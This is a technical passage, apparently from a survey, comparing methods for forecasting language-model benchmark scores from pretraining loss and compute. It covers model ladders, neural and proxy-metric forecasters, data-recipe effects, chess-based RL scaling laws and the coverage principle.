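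In the ladder results, the errors of the two stages compound on ARC-Challenge and offset each other on Social IQa. For ARC-Challenge, the first stage predicted too high a loss, and the link function predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss. Both errors lowered the forecast, so the error in the 7B model's predicted accuracy grew from 7.6% with the true loss to 16.9% with the predicted loss. For Social IQa, the predicted loss was also too high, but the error shrank from 4.7% to 2.0%, so the link function must have predicted too high an accuracy for a given loss.

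Over the eight benchmarks in the ladder table, the average error for the 7B model was 3.7% with the true loss and 5.9% with the predicted loss. Forecasting the loss therefore adds error on average, but most of the error would remain even with a perfect forecast. With the two noisy benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues set aside included, the averages are almost identical, at 5.8% each.

The direct law isn't more accurate on every benchmark either. Its relative errors were 3.7% on HellaSwag and 1.9% on PIQA over at most 2.7 doublings, while the ladder method had smaller errors on both over more than six doublings. The direct law was far more accurate on the two ARC tests. The models and test settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that using an intermediate loss always makes a forecast worse.

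Single-stage prediction can also fail. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from parameters and tokens in one step, their average errors exceeded 30 points. The formula and the distance to the target seem to matter at least as much as the number of stages. With two stages, a developer can see which one failed, whereas a direct law gives only the final error. The 7B forecast for CommonsenseQA had an error of 11.7% in the loss but only 1.0% in the link function, so the obvious priority would be a better loss forecast.

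### Forecasts without a fixed formula

The methods so far all assume the shape of the curve in advance. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network to predict a model's future scores. Its inputs are the model's past scores, with the training compute between them, and the probability the model assigned to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The individual probabilities show whether the model improved a little on every token or a lot on a few, which an average loss would hide.

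The network learned from 144 training runs of open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 curves. Hu and colleagues then gave it the first 20% of each new run and used it to predict the rest. Some new runs differed from the original 144 only in their random seed, but others used different data, had up to 12 billion parameters, or had an architecture that wasn't a pure transformer.

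The mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped function linking average loss to accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave this function the true loss at every future checkpoint, so none of its error came from forecasting the loss. Its error was around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on runs that differed only in their seed.

However, the network had an advantage of its own because it used the early scores of the run it was predicting, while the link function used only constants fitted to other runs. Across ten standard benchmarks, the average error was 3.6 points for the link function, 2.1 for a version of the network that received scores but no information about token probabilities, and 1.8 for the full network. About four fifths of the improvement was therefore possible without any loss data. Token probabilities reduced the error further, but a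 version that used their average had an error of 2.8 points, worse than the version without them.

The network also gives an 80% interval for each forecast. These intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. But the method requires a run that is already under way, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one. Going from 20% of a run to the end is 2.3 doublings of compute, all from training a model of fixed size for longer.

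Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, keep a simple curve but replace the loss with other metrics. They run an expert's worked solution to a problem through the model without generating any text. At each token, they record measures such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable, how highly the model ranks it, and how uncertain the model is. They then average each measure over the tokens, with weights that can emphasise, for example, rare tokens or places where the model is unsure. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 possible metrics.

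A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow a good solution written by an expert, and this ability can improve long before the benchmark score does. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. The experiments that ranked models and training data used other language models as the experts.

Patel and colleagues tested forecasts on OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. They chose the metric for each benchmark using only the early part of the run. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

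The new metrics gave the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with the new metrics and 9.4 with the loss. But on ARC-Easy it was 4.9 with the new metrics and 0.1 with the loss, and on OpenBookQA it was 6.9 with the new metrics and almost zero with compute. The comparison with the loss also seems to use values measured at the final checkpoint. If so, it tests the link between those values and accuracy rather than a complete forecast.

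Patel and colleagues also tested whether the metrics themselves can be forecast. They fitted power laws to the first 350,000 steps and extrapolated them to about four times the compute. On six harder reasoning benchmarks, the average error was 3% of the range that the metric covered during training. Both pretraining tests used a single run, so they don't show whether the same curves would hold for a larger model.

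The table compares the methods for which there are errors on individual benchmarks. The two-stage row for Krajewski and colleagues uses their S-shaped link.

| Method | Input | Formula | Compute range extrapolated | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | parameters and tokens | power law for task loss, then S-shaped link | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 |
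| Two-stage law (Krajewski and colleagues) | compute | power law for task loss, then S-shaped link | up to 6.7 times | 4.7 |
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | compute | −log Q = A/C^α | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 |
| Broken power law (Krajewski and colleagues) | compute | power law with one bend | up to 6.7 times | 2.5 |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | early scores and token probabilities | none fixed in advance | up to 5 times | 2.0 |
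| Metrics from expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | model's predictions on worked solutions | power law | 18 times | 2.4 |

The errors in the last column aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the benchmarks differ and a forecast over two doublings is easier than one over seven. The ladder method has one of the largest errors, but it also extrapolates over the most doublings. Even its 32-billion-parameter target took only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly four doublings less than the estimate for GPT-4.

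## When models with equal loss differ in capability

Every method that converts a loss into a score assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. Without this assumption, a link function fitted to small models could not reliably predict a large model's score. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call it the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds fairly well among models trained on the same data but fails when the training data differ.

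### Models trained on the same data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, then fitted a curve linking the two. They changed one part of the training setup at a time, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these fell on the same curve. A better architecture may reach a low loss with less compute, but that only moves a model further along the curve. If a change moves models off the curve, the same general loss comes with a different benchmark loss.

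The experiments started from a Llama model with 417 million parameters. One change replaced Llama, which is a transformer, with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Other changes affected the tokenizer, the number and width of the layers, the length of text the model processes at once, and optimiser settings such as the learning rate. None of these moved the curve much. Over general losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte, the area between the old and new curves was 0.01 for the tokenizer and 0.02 for each of the others, compared with 0.22 for a change of training data. No language model gets close to a loss of zero, so part of that range contains no models, and the areas are better for ranking the changes than for judging their size.

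A few models from other developers didn't fit the curve, even though their data and architecture matched. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues, who found that adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites another case. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Liu, Xie and colleagues found that models with similar losses could perform very differently on downstream tasks. They point to implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the text equally well. Training on the same data therefore doesn't guarantee equal abilities, even if the usual choices of architecture and settings make little difference.

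The curves in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' paper also show the loss on correct answers, whereas accuracy depends on the wrong options too. Their Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely there as on any other test.

Two smaller experiments did check accuracy. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that differed in where they placed the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Both designs followed the same trend between loss and accuracy on several easy benchmarks, in models of up to 134 million parameters. If equal loss means equal ability, a researcher can choose between two architectures by checking which reaches a given loss with less compute, without forecasting benchmark scores.

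Qin and colleagues varied how their models used a limited corpus. Some runs used each document once, and others repeated it many times. A third group also trained on paraphrases, which a small language model had produced by rewriting the documents as tables, questions and answers, or mathematics. Across all the runs, average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss. Average loss on the reference answers to harder tests, including GSM8K and HumanEval, also followed a single curve.

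Qin and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that validation loss is a sufficient statistic for capability, meaning that once the loss is known, no other fact about the training run improves predictions of capability. All the text came from a single corpus or paraphrases of it, and the models were small. The main results are averages, so differences on individual benchmarks can cancel out.

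### Changing the training data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained both architectures on three corpora. The table shows their larger models after about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, and the version of the Pile they used leaves out copyrighted text.

| Training data | Model | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on answers to five benchmarks |
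|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same average loss on general text as those trained on C4, but their losses on benchmark answers differ by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest general loss but do much worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

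Most of that 0.74 comes from MMLU, where the loss was 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. Without MMLU, the gap between the two corpora shrinks to less than 0.2, no larger than the gap between Llama and Mamba on FineWeb-Edu. Single pairs of models are therefore weak evidence, and the main evidence that the data has an effect is the curves fitted to many checkpoints.

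Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, give a formula for such curves. For models trained on a given corpus,

L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

Here L_train is the loss on the training corpus and E_train is its irreducible part. L_test is the loss on some other text, such as benchmark answers. E_test is the loss on that text that models trained on this corpus would approach with unlimited size and data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the relation a shifted power law because it is a power law after subtracting E_train from L_train and E_test from L_test. *K*, *κ* and E_test all depend on the corpus.

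Combining the formula with the compute law gives the gain per doubling. If the reducible training loss shrinks as C^−s, then

L_test − E_test ∝ C^(−κs)

If each doubling of compute removes 10% of the reducible loss on the training corpus, it removes about 5% on the other text when *κ* is 0.5 and about 15% when *κ* is 1.5.

For benchmark answers, *κ* was usually below 1. Each further reduction in training loss then lowers the test loss by more than the last, although the test loss still falls by a smaller percentage per doubling than the training loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that text resembling the benchmarks is rare in the training data, so models fit it only when they are larger or late in training. *κ* was above 1 when models trained on mostly English text were tested on code. Their loss on code fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above the loss that a model trained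 on code can reach. More compute can't close that gap, because the training data limits how low the loss can go.

The same form of law relates the training losses of two models that have the same size and number of tokens but different corpora. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted it to 528 models trained on six corpora, one of them entirely code, and checked it on 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much compute. Across pairs of corpora, *κ* ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and *K* from 0.55 to 1.72. If doubling compute removes 10% of the reducible loss on one corpus, it removes between 9% and 11% on another, but the absolute fall in nats varies much more. A corpus on which the loss falls faster isn't necessarily better, because each model is predicting different text.

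Their forecasts for the 3.3-billion-parameter models show the effect on benchmarks more directly. The simplest forecast assumed that a model trained on a new corpus would have the same loss on benchmark answers as one trained on FineWeb-Edu with equal compute. Its average error was 9% on HellaSwag and 25% on ARC-Easy. These corpora are very different, but smaller changes in the data can also affect scores. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on the same sources and changed only the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard tasks from BIG-Bench.

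### Changing the text used to measure the loss

Comparing models trained on different corpora requires a shared validation text, because their training losses aren't comparable. The choice of text can affect which corpus looks better.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, showed this with the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained for their law of average error. Some of these models were trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, an open collection that includes source code as well as web text. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted benchmark scores against loss on C4 and against loss on code in 100 programming languages.

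| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | both corpora follow the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions asked in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores are identical in both columns, and only the losses on the horizontal axis differ. The probable reason is that C4 contains very little code. A RedPajama model can reach a low loss on code while it is still fairly weak at English. A C4 model has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same loss, and by then it is better at English than the RedPajama model.

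Any validation text, even a mixture of web pages, code and other material, favours the corpus that resembles it most. A statement such as "corpus A gives more capability at the same loss" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text on which the loss was measured.

### How many tasks improve predictably

Lourie and colleagues also counted how often a single task follows a regular curve. They went through the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data and looked for scores that form a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They found this on 18 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 fell into five groups:

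- inverse, where scores get worse as the loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless, where scores show no clear relation to the loss
- breakthrough, where scores rise suddenly along an S-shaped curve

The 39% figure covers only these 46 tasks, which aren't a random sample of all tasks. Even if they were, the true share of predictable tasks could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half. Sorting the curves also takes judgement, particularly when a noisy trend is hard to tell from no trend. The breakthrough group counts as irregular because a straight line doesn't fit, but the model ladder of Bhagia and colleagues uses an S-shaped link for this pattern. A forecaster who allows S-shaped curves might count more tasks as predictable, though only if the small models' performance has already begun to rise.

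Part of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with a second set of models, which Magnusson and colleagues had trained for *DataDecide* (2025). The two studies shared ten tasks, and three of these gave clearly different trends:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The first study's software offered fewer answer options.
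- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was visible over the wider range in the first study.
- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

Lourie and colleagues excluded another task, Social IQa, because a version of the testing software had marked the wrong answers as correct. All the evidence comes from these two studies, and the models used from the second have at most 1 billion parameters. Many tasks that look trendless at this scale may be too hard for the models. The count is a good reason to check each task before extrapolating its results, but it doesn't show how many tasks would remain irregular in much larger models.

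The count is also compatible with Gadre and colleagues' success in predicting an average for the same models. If chance independently moves the score on each of 17 tasks by about 4 points, the average moves by only about 1 point. As Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, Gadre and colleagues claimed only that they could predict an average over carefully selected tasks.

### Giving some tokens more weight

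If the average loss mixes relevant and irrelevant tokens, an obvious remedy is to weight them. Ge and colleagues do this with what they call a capability salience vector, a list of weights with one entry for each token of a validation text. The capability score of a model is

S = −(1/n) × Σ wᵢ × ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where *n* is the number of characters in the text and *wᵢ* is the weight of token *i*. With every weight set to 1, this is the ordinary loss per character. An S-shaped curve then converts *S* into accuracy, with a separate set of weights for each benchmark.

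A small language model with an extra output layer computes the weights from the text. The procedure alternates between fitting the S-shaped curve to the known benchmark scores of many models and adjusting the output layer to reduce the remaining error. The validation text has only 550 examples, most of them from the benchmarks' own validation sets. On BBH, the largest weights go to tokens that the model can predict only by combining information from earlier in the text. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, for instance, a model has to keep track of the swaps to predict who holds which ball.

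Ge and colleagues used more than 50 open models from several developers. They fitted the weights to smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Weighted tokens | All tokens equal | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
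| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting reduced the error by a factor of about three to five on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, HellaSwag, the plain loss was slightly more accurate. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, which is close to what the plain loss measures, so there may have been less to gain from weighting.

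The loss on correct answers, shown in the last column, gave the worst forecasts on every benchmark. It had worked well in the model ladder, where all the models shared an architecture and training data. Ge and colleagues think this loss is sensitive to biases in the pretraining data, so its relation to accuracy differs between model families.

These results don't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the 50 models also differ in architecture and tokenizer, and many had been through post-training. The weights are fitted to benchmark scores, so they may pick out tokens that happen to separate strong models from weak ones without reflecting the ability being tested. The method also needs existing models with a spread of scores on the task, so it would be of little use when every model still scores zero.

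### Capability per doubling and the data recipe

A rate such as "three points per doubling" therefore applies only to a particular data recipe, meaning the choice of sources, their proportions and how developers filter them. The recipe affects both how quickly the loss falls and what score a given loss corresponds to on each benchmark. That is why the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to a mixture with code and maths didn't hold for their models trained only on C4. Even a loss threshold can change with the data, as it did between the two OpenLLaMA series.

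Better data can also raise a capability without visibly changing the general loss. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tokens in a validation text depend on arithmetic, and a developer adds worked problems to the training data. If the loss on each of those 20 tokens falls by 0.5 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.65 times as much probability as before. The average loss over all 1,000 tokens falls by 0.01 nats, about half the reduction from doubling compute at Chinchilla's size. If the new problems displace other text and the loss on each of the remaining 980 tokens rises by 0.01 nats, the average hardly changes, but scores on a maths benchmark could still improve a great deal.

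This affects estimates of effective compute. The efficiency factor of Ho and colleagues is based on reaching a fixed loss, so it would leave out most of the improvement in this example. In accuracy trends across many published models, those trained with more compute are often also newer and trained on better data, so part of the apparent gain from each doubling may come from the recipe.

A developer who changes the training corpus doesn't have to repeat every small experiment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues combined 88 small models trained on an old corpus with only eight trained on a new one. The resulting scaling law explained about 99% of the variation in training loss on the new corpus, almost as much as a law fitted to 88 models trained on it. Laws fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the corpus. Loss on benchmark answers was harder to predict.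 When they used eight small runs on the new corpus and a large run on the old one to forecast this loss for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, the error averaged 1.6% on HellaSwag but 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

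## What pretraining loss says about performance after post-training

The experiments so far mostly scored base models, which have only been pretrained. The models people use have also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), and pretraining loss describes only the starting point for those stages. It can still predict the finished model's abilities if models with lower pretraining loss also perform better after post-training. But post-training could close the gap between two base models or reverse their order.

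Checking this on large language models takes a lot of compute, because every pretrained model needs its own RL runs. Their training corpora are also so large and mixed that it is hard to tell which stage of training an ability came from. To get around both problems, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses small models trained to play chess.

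### The same stages on a chessboard

The models process each game as text, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Fine-tuning on chess puzzles then trained them to write out several possible continuations of the game in chess moves and choose one.

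In the RL stage, the model attempted each puzzle eight times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise, and training made the rewarded attempts more likely. RL takes 10 operations per parameter for each token: 2 to generate the token, 2 to check it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 to learn from it, as in pretraining.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations. They fitted

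pass@1 = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

where *L* is the pretraining loss on held-out games and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. The first term is the score after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The two functions are

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

g = constant + b × log₁₀ D + c × log₁₀ N

with *N* parameters and *D* pretraining tokens. Pretraining therefore helps in two ways, since a lower loss raises the score at a given RL budget and more pretraining tokens make the score rise faster during RL. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out, *b* was between 0.016 and 0.019. Ten times as many pretraining tokens thus adds a little under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The coefficient for model size was smaller, between 0.004 and 0.014.

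The straight line in log C_RL is a local approximation. As Shen and colleagues restate it, a law that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025 for a single model has an S-shape:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C_RL)^k)

Here *R₀* is the score before RL, *A* is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *k* sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 10%, has a ceiling of 40%, and *k* is 1. Doubling RL compute from C_mid adds 5 points, but doubling it from eight times C_mid adds only 1.6. Most of the chess runs stopped too early to estimate a ceiling. The exceptions were the 20-million-parameter runs, whose estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, and a linear fit to the loss explained 90% of the variation across the ten runs.

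### How well the chess law fits

Shen and colleagues fitted the main law only to scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models come close to their limit on easy ones. Pretraining loss predicted the runs' ranking by score after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10^20. It predicted exact scores less well before RL. A curve predicting score from loss explained only 70% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 98% of the variation in the fitted scores at 10^20 FLOP of RL.

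Some of those fitted scores are extrapolations. With the published batch size and response limit, 5,000 RL steps on the 20-million-parameter model take less than 10^19 FLOP, so its score at 10^20 FLOP comes from extending the fitted line.

Predictions for held-out runs are a better test because they can be compared with the models' actual scores. Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its whole RL curve. The typical error was 1.9 points when they estimated the run's pretraining loss from its size and token count, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. The typical error was 4.8 points when they predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the three smaller sizes.

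### What a doubling buys in each stage

The published constants let us compare a doubling of pretraining compute with a doubling of RL compute. The chess models' pretraining loss follows a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's, with an irreducible loss of 0.412 and exponents of 0.401 for parameters and 0.679 for data. Combining the exponents as before gives a compute exponent of 0.25, so each doubling removes about 16% of the reducible loss, compared with 10% to 12% for language. Shen and colleagues fitted f separately at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP of RL, and the difference between the two curves gives the gain from ten times as much RL.

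The reducible losses in this table are illustrative. Moving down one row takes about 16 times the pretraining compute.

| Reducible pretraining loss | pass@1 after 10^20 FLOP of RL | Points from doubling pretraining | Points from doubling RL | Implied RL share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.7 | 1.5 | 29% |

The last column follows from the two before it. At the best split of compute between pretraining and RL, one more FLOP adds the same amount to the score in either stage. Doubling the larger budget takes more compute, so it must add proportionally more points. In the middle row, doubling pretraining compute adds about four times as many points as doubling RL compute, so pretraining should get about four times as much compute as RL.

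The share for RL rises because better pretraining increases the gain from each doubling of RL compute, while the return to pretraining itself eventually falls as the reducible loss runs out. Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to search thousands of possible budgets and splits and found a similar range, from about 20% RL where the best model has 50 million parameters to 28% where it has 680 million. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The predicted score drops only slightly when the split is a few percentage points away from the best one.

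The 4.8-point error on the largest models is bigger than the gain from any single doubling in the table, so the law is more useful for choosing a rough split than for predicting the effect of one more doubling on a larger model.

### One attempt and sixteen attempts

RL improved pass@1 in all the runs. Pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly for the 20-million-parameter model, but for the larger models it stayed nearly flat and in some cases fell slightly. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL.

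Pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls, because RL may make a model more reliable on most problems while it no longer solves others at all. Suppose a model solves each puzzle in a set 20% of the time. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. If RL raises the success rate to 50% on nine tenths of the puzzles and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 more than doubles to 45%, but pass@16 falls to 90%.

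Shen and colleagues found signs of both changes when they compared the probabilities of individual moves before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves that were already likely even more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely.

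This bears on a dispute over whether RL teaches anything new. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts, and concluded that RL mainly reinforces existing behavior. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that RL combines old skills into new ones. In chess, the balance between these effects depended on puzzle difficulty. A forecast of post-trained performance has to specify the number of attempts, because the same RL run can look like a large gain at one attempt and no gain at sixteen.

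### How far chess can stand for language

Chess is a favourable case for predicting performance from pretraining loss, because all the models learned from the same kind of game record and the puzzles test the same activity. A language model's loss averages over recipes, court rulings and source code, so it is a much less direct measure of a particular skill such as mathematical ability. The comparisons between corpora also showed that loss no longer predicts performance reliably when the training data changes.

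Chess also has clearer rewards than many language tasks, which have several good answers or earn partial credit. A program can check each chess move exactly, and every puzzle has one designated solution. Shen and colleagues say their exponents shouldn't be read as predictions for language models. They also report failing to apply an intended adjustment for longer texts during fine-tuning, which hurt the smaller models most. That could have distorted the comparison between sizes.

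To see whether the pattern carries over, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained it with RL on maths problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining tokens improved faster.

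The maths experiment supports the direction of both effects but can't separate them. Along a single training run, the loss falls as the token count rises, so either could explain the higher score or the faster improvement. The chess experiment used four model sizes, so it could vary one without the other. The maths experiment also used a single corpus, so it doesn't test whether models with the same loss before RL but different training data reach the same score afterward.

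### Coverage and the chance of finding a good answer

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite other experiments, including work by Springer and colleagues (2025), in which a lower pretraining loss did not lead to a better model after post-training. They argue that post-training depends on whether the model gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them, which the average loss doesn't measure.

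Their measure compares the model with the distribution that produced its training data. For a number of attempts *N*, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that (data's probability of a response) ÷ (model's probability of it) ≥ N

where the responses are drawn from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least *N* times too unlikely. A lower value is better, despite the name.

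Take two models and a set of questions that each have one correct answer:

- Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on every question.
- Model B gives it 100% on half the questions and 1% on the other half.

Model A's loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats per answer. Model B's losses are 0 and 4.6 nats, which also average 2.3. Their results are very different:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
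| Loss per answer | 2.3 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Cov₁₆ | 0% | 50% |
| pass@1 | 10% | 50.5% |
| pass@16 | 81% | 57% |
| pass@100 | almost 100% | 82% |

Model B does far better than Model A with one attempt but clearly worse with sixteen. RL also has less to learn from in Model B's attempts. The method used in the chess experiments compares each attempt's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Model A has a mixture of successes and failures on about 57% of questions, compared with about 4% for Model B, because Model B always solves the easy half and rarely solves any of the hard half.

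Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that samples *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N falls short of a reference policy for the task by an amount equal, up to constant factors, to the coverage profile measured against that policy. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

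A low loss does guarantee some coverage. For *N* of at least e (about 2.7),

Cov_N ≤ (reducible loss of the whole response) / (ln N − 1)

For the two models above, all 2.3 nats are reducible, so the bound at 100 attempts is 2.3/3.6, or 64%. The true values are 0% for Model A and 50% for Model B. The guarantee becomes useless for long responses because it depends on the total loss across all tokens. A reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. To reduce the shortfall to 10%, the corresponding rule for Best-of-N would require about e^(10/0.1) samples, or roughly 10^43.

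Real models need far fewer, and the main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* helps explain why. It shows that when a model learns by next-token prediction, its coverage can improve faster than its cross-entropy as the training data grows. The result doesn't depend on response length, and coverage improves even faster for larger *N*.

Loss depends on how badly a model misses rare cases, while coverage depends only on how often it misses by more than a factor of *N*. For example, if a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses on average, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 tosses contain no heads. A model that copies the observed frequencies would then give heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss would be infinite because heads can still occur, but its coverage would fail on only 0.1% of tosses.

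The theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained could match the data distribution exactly. Applying it to a particular task also assumes that the data contains good answers to that task. We would not expect any amount of next-token prediction to give good coverage of a skill missing from the corpus.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task whose data distribution they knew. The reducible loss kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. With many attempts, coverage predicted pass@N better than loss. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of each response, so developers can't measure coverage directly. Chen and colleagues propose running tournaments between checkpoints instead. In the graph task, checkpoints chosen this way did better under repeated sampling than those with the lowest loss.

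The chess results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning, pretraining loss tracked pass@16 even more closely than pass@1, so models with lower loss generally found more of the answers. The theory explains why that relation can fail to hold, and why a developer choosing between checkpoints for RL should also check pass@k at a large *k*.

### The best scores at each pretraining budget

Post-training recipes differ so much that two models built on the same base model can score very differently. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask what score a developer could reach with good post-training, given the compute used to train the base model. They use compute because developers report it more consistently than any other resource.

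Their data covers about 7,000 models. About 5,000 results come from existing evaluations, mainly the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. They tested the rest themselves. For each benchmark they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, using an S-curve:

attainable score = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here y₀ is the floor, *H* is the height of the rise, and *a* and *b* set its position and steepness. The fit penalises a prediction that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which places the curve near the top of the data.

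Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a single outlier can set the maximum. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate the cause, but they note that isolated results like this can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions.

They split the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and checked each fit against the next period's models.

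| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Result with later models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | somewhat too low at first |
| BBH | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | too low |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | stable |

The curves for four of the six benchmarks carried over from one generation of models to the next. On MATH Level 5, later models beat the curve more often than expected. The results were similar for the newly tested models, among which the mathematics boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end.

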